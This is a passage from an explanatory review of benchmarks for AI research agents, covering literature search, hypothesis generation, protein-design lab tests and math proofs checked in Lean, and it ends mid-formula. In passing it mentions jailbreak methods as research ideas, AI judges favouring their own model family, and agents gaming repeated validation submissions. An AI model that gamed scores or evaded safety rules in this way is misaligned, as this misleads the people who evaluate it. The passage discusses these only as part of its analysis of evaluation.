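Reference lists vary for other reasons too. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) asked an AI judge to rate how relevant each reference in 250 computer science papers was to the paper that cited it. The judge rated 51% of the human authors' references as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% and 88% for lists of the same length from the two best AI systems. The human authors were also about 2.5 times as likely to cite themselves or a co-author.

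This doesn't show that the AI lists were better. The judge saw only the title and abstract of each cited paper, so it would probably rate a paper on a standard method or software as irrelevant even if the authors had used it. Sahu and colleagues accept that such citations are legitimate, and did not check the judge's ratings against human ones. But the result makes it hard to treat a human reference list as the set of papers that every good review must cite.

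Coverage depends heavily on the length of the list. The best system found 10% of the human references in its top 20 papers, 22% in its top 100 and 52% in its top 1,000. It passed 80% only with about 10,000 papers, far more than anyone could cite. It also had the full text of each paper, whereas an agent writing a review usually starts with only a topic.

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that a human-written section is only one reasonable answer, so they count only the important references and also rate the relevance of each source without using the human list. However, their AI model agreed with the majority of human experts only 65.9% of the time about which references were important (a kappa of about 0.32). Sahu and colleagues would report coverage alongside relevance, variety and the share of citations to collaborators, without treating any of these measures as the truth.

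Coverage of 20% therefore doesn't mean that a review missed 80% of what mattered. But the systems also missed most of the essential facts, which is harder to attribute to differences in taste.

### Screening studies for medical reviews

A systematic review in medicine tries to find every study that bears on a narrow question, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure in people over 70. The reviewers run a broad database search, which may return thousands of studies, and then decide which to keep. Researchers test an AI system on this selection step by giving it the same search results and comparing its choices with the reviewers'.

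The result is described by sensitivity, the share of relevant studies that the system keeps, and specificity, the share of irrelevant studies that it rejects. Suppose a search returns 5,000 studies, of which 100 are relevant. If the system keeps 95 of the relevant studies and rejects 4,410 of the 4,900 irrelevant ones, its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 90%. The reviewers then have 585 studies to read instead of 5,000, but they miss five relevant ones.

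Accuracy would be misleading here because a system that rejected every study would be right 98% of the time. Missing a relevant study is also worse than including an irrelevant one, since it could change the conclusion about the drug rather than just waste a few minutes. But sensitivity counts all relevant studies equally, so missing the largest trial lowers it no more than missing a small, weak one.

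This design tests selection after someone else has done the search, and its answer key again consists of human decisions. *LABBench2* has a related task based on 100 systematic reviews. Each question names a study that a panel of experts rejected as evidence for a particular research question. Because the agent is told of the rejection, the task is closer to explaining an exclusion than to deciding on one.

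### Tasks from academic seminars

In *DeepResearch Arena*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid published answer keys. They transcribed recordings of more than 200 academic seminars in 12 disciplines and had an AI model pick out promising ideas, such as unsolved problems or testable claims. The model turned these into more than 10,000 tasks. Some require a literature survey, and others a hypothesis or an experimental design. The researchers tested eight systems on the 100 tasks that another AI model ranked highest.

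An AI judge extracts key points from the web pages that a report cites, then checks whether the report supports, contradicts or omits each one. No one has to write an answer key, but the judge takes no key points from papers that the report doesn't cite. On the English tasks, a small version of GPT-4o with search supported 78.7% of its key points while citing about four sources per report. OpenAI's o4-mini deep research agent supported almost the same share, 77.2%, while citing about 30.

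A second score, based on a checklist that an AI model writes for each task, separated the two more clearly, with 4.03 for the deep research agent and 2.23 for the small model. Both kinds of score correlated with human ratings at about 0.8, but the human graders used the same criteria as the judge, so they could have overlooked the same missing papers.

Wan and colleagues chose seminars because models rarely train on recordings of them. To test for leaks, they gave each model the first half of a task and compared its continuation with the real second half, and no model came close. But an AI model had written the tasks from the transcripts, so the other models had little chance to memorise the wording. The test doesn't show whether the models had trained on papers in which the speakers described the same research.

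### Conflicting studies

Skarlinski and colleagues came closest to testing whether a system can handle conflicting evidence. Their system, ContraCrow, extracts the claims from a paper, uses PaperQA2 to search for evidence against each one, and rates how strongly the literature contradicts it. In 93 randomly chosen biology papers, it found an average of 2.34 contradicted claims per paper.

Experts who read ContraCrow's reasoning and sources agreed with 70% of the contradictions they checked. The researchers worried that seeing the reasoning might have swayed the experts, so they ran a harder test in which experts read the same passages as ContraCrow without seeing its verdict. These experts agreed with each other on 75.5% of claims and with ContraCrow on only 60.4%. The researchers suspect that ContraCrow was overconfident.

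Finding a contradiction is also easier than resolving it. Later research had disproved one flagged claim, that a certain protein occurs only in the fluid inside human cells, so a reviewer could follow the newer evidence. Another claim concerned LEF1, a protein in colorectal tumours. A 2010 study had linked it to longer survival, and a study a year later linked it to shorter survival. Several later papers agreed with the second study, but a reviewer would still have to compare the patients and methods to explain why the first had found the opposite. The experts checked only whether the claims conflicted, so ContraCrow could score well without trying to explain why.

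## Tests of hypothesis generation

To settle the question left open by the conflicting studies of LEF1, a researcher needs a hypothesis, a proposed explanation that an experiment could support or refute. A good hypothesis is new, plausible, testable and worth testing, but these qualities often conflict. For example, the idea that exhaust masks the scent of clover is plausible, but other biologists may already have tested it. Few biologists would believe that bees avoid the field because of the colour of passing cars, so that idea is probably new.

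Finding out whether a hypothesis is right can take months or years of work. In a 2025 survey of AI systems for science, Xie and colleagues concluded that AI could propose hypotheses about as novel as those of experts, but that it was still difficult to judge how feasible or important those hypotheses were. Researchers have tested AI systems by asking experts to rate a system's ideas, checking whether it can find a known explanation, asking it to forecast existing results, and paying for experiments to test its ideas.

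### Blind ratings by experts

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from AI with ideas from experts in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Forty-nine researchers each had ten days to write one idea and were paid $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting, or instructing, language models, because such projects are cheap enough to carry out later.

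For each human idea, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced one on the same topic. It searched for related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas for each of seven topics, and removed near-duplicates, which left about 5%, or 200 per topic. The model then ranked these by comparing two at a time over five rounds. When tested with this method on pairs of conference submissions, it picked the accepted paper over the rejected one 71.4% of the time. Some of that accuracy may have come from recall, since the reviews were public.

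Presentation could easily have influenced the ratings, so all the ideas followed one template and an AI model rewrote them in a single style. In a small test, experts did no better than guessing when they tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones after this rewriting. In the main study, 79 reviewers wrote 298 blind reviews. They also rated a third group of 49 ideas, which one of the researchers had picked from the agent's output. Only 17 of those were among the agent's own top choices.

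Reviewers rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones (p < 0.05). Si and colleagues compared the average scores using Welch's t-test, which does not assume that both sets of scores are equally spread out. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance when a study makes several comparisons. The AI ideas seemed slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to confirm this.

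Each idea received about two reviews, so its novelty score depends heavily on what those reviewers happen to have read. Rating ideas one at a time also doesn't show how similar they are to each other, and 95% of the agent's ideas were near-duplicates. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead compares the whole range of AI ideas with the range of ideas in human papers.

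### The same ideas after execution

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested whether ideas from the first study worked by recruiting 66 people to carry them out. Participants chose their preferred topics but received an idea at random, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. Forty-three participants finished, completing 19 human ideas and 24 AI ones. One project ended because the idea was too vague, and the other dropouts left for personal reasons.

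Each participant had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could adjust details such as the dataset but not the method itself, and they submitted their code and a short paper. Then 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews, using nearly the same form as in the first study, with scores from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | p-value for the difference in change |
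|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 0.004 |

The AI ideas started significantly ahead on all four measures and lost the whole lead. The p-values are based on how much each idea's score changed. This removes the large differences in quality between individual ideas, so 43 projects are enough for a clear result.

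It is less clear that the human ideas were better in the end. They scored higher on all four measures, but none of the differences was significant when each idea counted once. Counting every review separately makes three of the four differences significant, but several reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general.

Careless execution probably doesn't explain the drop. Participants spent less time on the AI ideas (94 hours on average, compared with 113 for the human ideas), but reviewers gave both groups almost identical marks for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. Cost-cutting explains a little of the drop. Six AI ideas and no human ones originally included evaluation by people, which the participants replaced with automatic evaluation. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

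The more likely cause is that reviewers often assumed a method would work when they had only a proposal, but could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs once it had been tested. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", got a low overall score because it hardly improved on a basic prompt asking for empathy.

The AI ideas lost a full point for novelty after execution, even though poor results can't directly make an idea less novel. Reviewers who saw a method fail may have marked it down on every measure, since the overall score after execution was closely correlated with all the others. Scores before execution were mostly only weakly related to those after it, and for excitement about AI ideas the relationship was moderately negative.

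Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now a very old model, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can propose. But the reviewers were human experts, and there is no reason to think that experts have become better at predicting results from a proposal.

### Automated ratings under a fixed budget

Repeating such a study for every new model would be expensive. *AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated judge instead. Half of its 100 machine-learning tasks come from workshops' calls for papers and half from open problems listed in surveys. Each proposal must fit a budget of four graphics processors for a total of 200 hours, $200 of access to AI models, eight weeks, and 40 hours of human labelling. The judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scores each proposal from 1 to 5 on 12 dimensions of validity, novelty and feasibility.

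Eight harnesses, all running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, had average scores between 4.02 and 4.31. Most validity and feasibility scores were close to 5, so the ranking depended mainly on novelty. All eight scored low on "scenario novelty", which requires a new setting that forces a redesign of the method, with a best average of 1.87.

The high feasibility scores seem to conflict with Si and colleagues' finding that people were better than AI at planning affordable experiments. Models have improved since then, and an agent that knows the exact budget can easily write a plan that fits it. But nobody carried out the plans, and no human ratings support the feasibility scores.

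Zhou and colleagues compared the novelty scores with peer reviews of 600 papers from three conferences. For the novelty of the problem and the method, the judge was within one point of the reviewers on 94–97% of papers and matched them exactly on 43–58%. The one-point margin was easy to meet because average scores were close to 3, and a judge that gave every paper a 3 would be within one point whenever the reviewers' score was between 2 and 4.

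The reviewers' scores came from Gemini 3.7 Flash, which converted their comments into numbers. It also scored the papers separately from their titles and abstracts, so some of the agreement may come from using the same model for both sets of scores.

Judges may also favor models from their own family. When Zhou and colleagues ran eight models in the same harness, the Gemini judge ranked Gemini 3.7 Flash first, while a second judge, GPT-5 mini, ranked GPT-5.4 mini first. Both ranked Llama 4 Scout last, so the choice of judge probably doesn't change the ranking of models that differ greatly in quality.

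The most useful result may be about the variety of proposals, and it doesn't depend on the quality scores. Each survey listed several open problems, and 59.4% of the proposals from the eight harnesses addressed the most popular one. The share fell to 40.4% with eight different models in one harness. Laboratories that all used the same model could therefore work on the same problem, even if each proposal looked original on its own.

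### Recovering a known mechanism

Researchers can also test hypothesis generation using a discovery that scientists have already made. They give a system the evidence available before the discovery and check whether it proposes the explanation that later work supported. The answer is known, but contamination is a risk because the model may have been trained on the later paper or may find it on the web.

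Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, tried to prevent recall by moving known mechanisms into unfamiliar data. For their benchmark, MechHypoBench, they took mechanisms from 244 papers in 14 fields, turned each into equations, and paired it with one of 150 real datasets from a separate source. The dataset supplied the conditions, such as temperatures or doses, and the equations generated the outcomes, with some noise added. The researchers also replaced terms that might remind an agent of the original paper.

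Suppose the rule is that exhaust keeps bees away only when the air is still and they have already found a better field. The agent would receive bee counts generated from that rule, along with records of traffic, wind, earlier visits and the stage of the flowering season. It would have to notice that traffic affects the counts only on some days, and then explain why.

The agent writes its hypothesis in ordinary language, so a program can't compare it with a stored answer. Instead, a separate AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reads only the hypothesis and predicts how the outcome would differ between two hidden conditions that differ in only one respect. For the clover, the two conditions might have the same traffic but different wind. The score is the share of comparisons for which the model correctly predicts an increase, a decrease or no change.

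Xie, Long and colleagues gave the same model several other texts as controls.

| Text given to the interpreting model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No hypothesis | 16.7% | 16.8% |
| A mismatched hypothesis | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| Hypotheses from Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7% | 28.8% |
| Hypotheses from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best agent | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| The true mechanism in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
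| The true mechanism with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |

The controls show that a mismatched hypothesis scores about 40%, so a score of 40% isn't evidence that an agent partly understands the mechanism. The last two rows show that the interpreting model can make the right predictions from a good explanation, so most of the agents' errors don't come from that model.

The benchmark grades a task's difficulty by how well a simple statistical rule that considers one factor at a time does on it. On easy tasks, the rule gets 70% to 90% of comparisons right, while the best agent got 65%. This comparison is slightly unfair to the agent, because tasks count as easy when the rule does well on them, and because the rule answers directly, whereas the agent has to put its reasoning into words for another model. On hard tasks, the rule gets at most 40% right, and the best agent got 51%.

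A second score penalises confident mistakes. It averages −ln(p), where p is the probability that the interpreting model gave to the correct outcome. Lower is better, and giving all three outcomes equal probability would score 1.10. On hard tasks the best agent scored 1.32, which is worse than that baseline, because its hypotheses too often led the interpreting model to be confident in a wrong outcome. Mismatched hypotheses scored 3.15.

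Some of the low scores came from runs that produced no valid answer, which were scored as having no hypothesis. Depending on the model and harness, this happened in between 11 and 86 of the 300 runs. Agents also overlooked patterns in the data. In a trial on 40 tasks, giving them summaries of how the outcome varied with the conditions raised their scores by ten percentage points, while telling them to keep structured notes added only about two.

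Replacing the original terms protects against recall, but it also removes some of the clues that would remind a scientist of likely explanations. A chemist who sees a reaction slow down, for example, would think of the usual causes. The benchmark therefore measures the ability to infer a rule from data more than the ability to use a field's knowledge. It also has no human baseline, so it is unclear how many of the hard mechanisms a good scientist would recover.

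### Forecasting which idea will work

Researchers would save a lot of time if they could tell in advance which ideas would fail. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether a system built on a language model can do this. The system reads two ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and predicts which scored better on a set of benchmarks. All 1,585 test pairs date from after the underlying model's training data ended, so the system is unlikely to be recalling the results.

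A system trained on 6,000 other pairs of ideas chose correctly 77% of the time. On NLP ideas, where human experts also made forecasts, it was right 64.4% of the time and beat the experts by a large margin. OpenAI's o3, which had access to the same retrieved papers but no special training, did no better than guessing. Newer general models may do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that a strong model can tell which research ideas will work.

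Even moderate accuracy can be valuable when there are many ideas to choose from. Suppose a laboratory compares eight ideas in a three-round knockout tournament. If the forecaster picks the better idea in each pair 64.4% of the time, independently, the best idea wins the tournament 27% of the time (0.644³), compared with 12.5% by chance. At 77% accuracy, it wins 46% of the time.

Two methods can rank differently on different benchmarks. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) therefore takes its pairs of methods from public leaderboards and tells the forecaster which benchmark will decide the winner. It trains fairly small models (eight billion parameters) to predict the winner.

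Published papers and leaderboards are a biased sample, because people rarely publish ideas that failed completely. The 2025 study also tested its system on unpublished ideas, including some from an AI agent, a test closer to how a laboratory would use the system. But forecasting only requires choosing between two ideas that someone else has supplied, and the better one may still not be worth the effort.

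### Laboratory tests

In biology, the most convincing test of a hypothesis is usually an experiment. Google's AI co-scientist and Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, proposed new treatment targets or new uses for existing drugs, and laboratories tested some of their proposals. Si and colleagues object that such studies tested only one or two AI ideas each, too few to estimate how often the ideas are right.

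Anthropic's protein-design projects tested far more hypotheses. They involved minibinders, small proteins designed to attach tightly to a target, which is the first step in the action of many drugs. Each design is in effect a narrow hypothesis that a particular protein will bind to a particular target.

In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), people chose the targets and wrote a prompt of roughly 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Without scientific guidance, Claude then decided where on each target to bind, ran existing protein-design programs, and selected the designs for testing. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested 1,320 designs for 15 targets. They found 354 designs that bound to their targets, with at least one for 14 of the 15 targets.

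Between 22.6% and 35.1% of designs bound to their targets, depending on the model and on whether it worked on all the targets at once. Anthropic compares this with a typical rate of 10–15%, which it calculated from a public database. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the database covers other targets and other teams. Finding binders for 14 targets is less remarkable than the hit rate, because with 30 designs for a target, even a 10% chance of success per design would produce at least one binder 96% of the time. In practice, rates varied widely, and none of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein passed.

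Adaptyv had held an open competition for a target called RBX1, which allows a closer comparison. Claude's hit rate was 40%, compared with 3.7% for the entrants, and its top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winning entry. But Claude could use up to 2,500 hours on high-end graphics processors for each target, probably much more than most entrants had. In *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, Wilke (2026) accepts that Claude did very well but does not conclude that the problem is solved. Wilke also points out that Adaptyv was Anthropic's partner in the comparison.

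In the second project, an unreleased Claude model designed proteins to bind scorpion neurotoxins. According to Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026), the model worked from one prompt and four follow-ups, which Anthropic had developed with Citrini Research, a financial research firm. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Шанс на порятунок* (2026) reports that Claude generated 318,484 candidate proteins in 64 hours and used other programs to screen them against five toxins. Claude chose 180 for testing, and researchers used the model to add another 31.

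To pass, a design had to bind stably in both companies' laboratories, reach a set strength, and show no detectable binding to an unrelated human protein. Seventeen of the 211 designs (8%) passed. This rate is lower than in the earlier project, but the standard was stricter and many of the designs were meant to bind several toxins at once, which is harder. None of the multi-toxin designs passed. Of the 60 designs for a single toxin, 11 passed. The other six successful designs may have been among the 31 that researchers helped to add, so the 17 should not all be credited to Claude's own selection.

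The project also doesn't show how good the selection was. Only about one candidate in 1,500 was tested in a laboratory, and the rest may have included many binders or almost none. Testing a random sample of the rejected candidates would help settle this.

Binding is also only an early step towards an antivenom. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identifies 17 Scorpion Toxin Binders From Claude Designs* (2026) notes that none of the proteins had been shown to neutralise venom. DTU's *AI designed proteins neutralise snake toxins* (2025) describes an earlier project led by human scientists. Its proteins kept 80–100% of mice alive after lethal doses of certain cobra toxins, although they did not yet protect against whole venom.

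Automated laboratories can shorten the wait for results. *AI Scientists「终极大考」* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes AI Scientists' Last Exam, in which models propose experiments, laboratory robots carry them out, and the models revise their plans based on the measurements. The first round's 4,079 experiments took about 11 minutes each on average. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 41.19 out of 100. The experiments were ones that robots could repeat cheaply, such as adjusting an acidity-sensitive mixture.

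### Where the designs disagree

The cost of a test depends mostly on whether anyone has to do the research. In the NLP studies, reviewing an idea cost about $50, while paying someone to carry it out cost about $2,700.

| Design | New ideas | Truth | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rating | Yes, as far as the reviewers know | Reviewers guess | About $50 per idea for reviews | About a week |
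| Recovering a known mechanism | No | Checked against the known mechanism | Mainly computing | Up to 30 minutes per run for most agents |
| Forecasting | Usually no | Checked against existing results | Mainly computing, plus experts for a human baseline | None for published ideas |
| Carrying out an NLP project | Yes | Observed, then judged by reviewers | About $2,700 per idea in pay | Up to three months |
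| Laboratory testing of proteins | Yes, but for a target people chose | Observed for binding only | Heavy computing and laboratory fees | Weeks |

The delay in the last row covers only the testing. Twist Bioscience reports in *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* that it tested 1,260 designs in less than three weeks, but *Citrini Therapeutics* (Citrini, 2026) describes three months of work with Anthropic's model. A test in animals would take even longer.

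The clearest disagreement is between ratings and results. Experts preferred the AI ideas before anyone tried them but not afterward, and in the forecasting study a trained model predicted results much better than experts did. Both findings suggest that an expert's opinion of a proposal is weak evidence that it will work. Automated ratings may have the same weakness, since o3 did no better than chance at picking the better of two ideas. When an expert and a forecasting model disagree about whether one NLP method will beat another, the forecast probably deserves more weight, but an expert is still needed to judge whether the idea matters.

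The protein results look much better than those from MechHypoBench, although both come from 2026. This is partly because Claude could submit 30 designs for a target and succeed if one bound, whereas an agent in MechHypoBench had to commit to a single explanation. The protein work also had specialised programs that could reject many bad designs before anyone paid to test them. The biologist with the clover has no such program, and has time to test perhaps one or two explanations in one summer.

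## Research problems with an automatic check

Mathematicians and programmers can often use a program to check their results. A proof checker verifies that each step of an argument follows from earlier ones, and a scoring program measures something like the accuracy of a model or the speed of a piece of code. Neither needs a rubric or a reference answer, and anyone who repeats the check should get the same result.

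OpenAI had no automatic check in February 2026, when it ran an internal model on the ten research-level questions of First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians. The model had to write complete arguments in specialised fields, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such arguments are hard to verify without expert review. For its larger results later that year, OpenAI released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

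### Proposing, testing and keeping what improves

An agent uses an automatic check in a loop. It proposes a solution, runs the check, keeps the solution if it beats the best so far, and uses the result to decide what to try next. In AlphaEvolve, an early example from 2025, a language model suggests changes to a program, an evaluator scores each new version, and the search continues from the versions that scored well.

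With a reliable checker, even a very low success rate can be enough to solve a problem. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 at a proof is correct. If the attempts are independent, 10,000 attempts have a more than 99.99% chance of including at least one correct proof, and the checker will find it. Without a checker, experts would have to read thousands of wrong arguments, many of them persuasive.

Matrix multiplication shows how a score can guide the search. The school method multiplies two 2-by-2 grids of numbers using eight multiplications, and in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. If a method multiplies k-by-k grids with m multiplications, applying it repeatedly to blocks of a large n-by-n grid takes about n^e operations, where

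e = log(m) / log(k)

A method for multiplying 2×2 matrices can be applied recursively to larger ones, and the fewer multiplications it uses, the more slowly the running time grows with matrix size. With eight multiplications, the time for n×n matrices grows as n³, and with seven it grows as about n^2.81. A program can check that a proposed method is correct by expanding its formulas, then score it by counting the multiplications.

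A proof checker gives much less guidance, because an almost complete proof doesn't get a high score. Agents can partly get around this by checking each step as they go, though a valid step may not bring them closer to a proof. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent that proposes proof strategies and verifies the steps in Lean. The agent solved nine previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

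A score can also improve without bringing the real goal within reach. The Riemann hypothesis says that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Even a proof that the share was 100% wouldn't have settled the hypothesis, because there could still be exceptions too rare to affect the percentage.

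People still have to make sure that the program checks the right thing. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean can confirm that an argument follows from its definitions, but that experts have to compare the formal statement with the theorem they care about. This is usually far less work than checking the whole proof.

### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

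Models improved quickly on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best models solved fewer than 2% of its problems in November 2024. On Tier 4, a harder set added later, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored that on a revised version. Tier 4 can therefore no longer separate the strongest systems. The people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so the scores don't show whether a model can solve a problem that nobody has solved.

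In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported a model's results on ten open problems. The model used about $2,000 worth of tokens, at OpenAI's usual prices, to find the solutions. People then worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model wrote each argument in Lean.

The next month OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The question dates back to Jean Leray's work in 1934. The institute's official wording, from 2000, has four versions. Versions A and B state that smooth solutions always exist, while C and D state that they can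 break down.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved C and D. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once, with tools for running code and a saved copy of the internet. They found a vortex that narrows and speeds up until its speed becomes infinite, although its energy stays finite. The proof was ready about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean. The work on this problem used about 130 billion tokens.

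OpenAI's staff chose the problems and gave different versions to separate groups of agents. One group of nearly 100 agents solved a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction). The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best insights and share them between groups. OpenAI doesn't mention its staff contributing any mathematical ideas, but they did decide when to switch problems.

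Other mathematicians had already found a way to approach the problem. Versions C and D allow a "smooth", or mathematically well-behaved, outside force to act on the fluid, as Quanta Magazine explains. Scientific American reports that most experts left the force out, assuming that it made no difference, until Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realised that it might be enough to make the equations break down. In August, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, working with language models, used Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach to prove that the Euler equations break down under a smooth force.

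OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that it later connected with Buckmaster and Alpöge. It acknowledges that their Euler result came first and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. But the two had used OpenAI's products, and the company can't rule out that anonymised data from that use helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. Unpublished progress on an unsolved problem could conceivably reach a model in this way, even though there is no published answer to leak. OpenAI says the two sets of proofs differ significantly.

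In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began in an easier setting, then steered the work towards another where two ideas looked likely to combine. Alpöge says Claude made a key suggestion near the end. The archive also contains a proof of a generalisation to a wider family of functions.

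Alpöge directed the mathematics in one of the two Millennium proofs, while OpenAI's staff mainly directed the agents' effort in the other. It is hard to say how far Claude would have got without Alpöge, but at least one of the decisive ideas in the Riemann proof came from the AI. That late suggestion doesn't fit the common expectation that people will take the creative parts and AI will do most of the technical work. Willison (2026) quotes an article about the mathematician Terence Tao, who foresees large collaborations divided this way.

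### How many problems the AI tried

OpenAI's October 2026 release gives some idea of how often AI succeeds on open problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises statistics on how many problems the model attempted, as well as summaries of its reasoning for ten results. The average result took about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking.

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the 722 papers into 372 groups. If each group answers one problem, the model solved roughly 9% of the problems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, gives a count of 706 results, and the coverage that Torres cited gives 377. Some of these figures probably count papers, while others count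 groups of related papers.

A success rate of 9% is more impressive on open problems than it would be on an exam. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the successes took one prompt to one agent. But the rate depends on which 4,000 problems OpenAI picked. The release includes Lean versions of many of the proofs, and experts have to check the rest, as they did for First Proof.

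These results also go well beyond what AlphaEvolve achieved in 2025. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians who tried it on 67 problems, told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of their results in a few months. AlphaEvolve was useful mainly because it could work in many areas. By contrast, experts had failed to answer the Navier–Stokes question for about 90 years.

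### Results about algorithms

Theoretical computer science has similar open problems, many of them about how fast the number of steps grows as the input gets larger. For matrix multiplication, decades of work had lowered the exponent in this growth rate to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 2.25. In November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

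Showing that the exponent is at most 9/4 only takes a method that reaches it, which an agent can look for by improving a score. Proving that the method is optimal, so that the exponent is also at least 9/4, means ruling out every faster method, including ones nobody has thought of, and this can't be done by trying more methods. For two grids with 10,000 rows and columns each, the exponents alone suggest about a billion operations instead of the school method's trillion. The actual numbers could be much higher because the exponent leaves out constant factors.

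Also in October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two hypotheses that researchers had long relied on. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened. The first hypothesis concerned the 3SUM problem, which is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. A straightforward method takes about n² steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent. The second hypothesis made the same claim about the exponent of 3 for the all-pairs shortest paths problem, which is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. The exponents fell to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

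For a list of a billion numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent would save less than 2% of the steps, even if the new method had no overhead. The result matters because researchers had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems cannot be solved much faster, and those arguments have now lost their support. The discovery would have earned almost no credit on a test that scored algorithms by running time. It is important because people had already asked whether the exponent could be lowered at all.

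### Fixed scores in machine learning

Some machine learning benchmarks use the same loop. In RE-Bench, from 2024, AI agents and human experts worked on seven research-engineering problems under time limits, and a program scored their solutions. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, agents from 2024 and 2025 did better than experts on such tasks when time was short, helped by their quick proposals, but worse when there was plenty of time, which the experts used better.

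Kirgis and colleagues describe PostTrainBench, which gives agents a fixed amount of time to improve small language models and then scores the models on question answering. ResearchGym (2026) also scores agents on a fixed measure for each task. According to a comparison of benchmark designs in *ARE-bench* (2026), neither RE-Bench nor ResearchGym starts from a researcher's real request or places the agent in a half-finished project.

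Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, has 29 open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as speeding up a language model on ordinary processors. Agents get 24 hours for each task, longer than most such tests allow, and have no internet access. They can submit any number of times and receive a validation score after each submission, but a separate hidden test determines their result.

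The hidden test is necessary because an agent that submits often enough will eventually score well by luck. Suppose it submits 100 models that are all truly 80% accurate and tests each on 1,000 examples. If the errors are independent, the best of the 100 will typically appear about 83% accurate. An agent that keeps the highest scorer would record an improvement of about three percentage points, although no model was better than the first.

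To combine tasks with different measures, Bespoke Labs converts each score to a reward. A trivial solution usually gets 0 and a strong reference solution 0.5. For measures with a known best value, such as accuracy, the formula starting from 0 is

reward = u / (1 + u), where u = log(d₀/d) / log(d₀/d_ref)

Here d is the agent's distance from a perfect score, d₀ is the trivial solution's distance, and d_ref is the reference solution's. If the trivial solution is 50% accurate and the reference solution is 90% accurate, an agent that reaches 98% has cut the error from 50% to 2%, so u is 2 and the reward is 0.67.

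The final ranking uses the average reward over the whole run:

AUARC = Σ rᵢΔtᵢ / T

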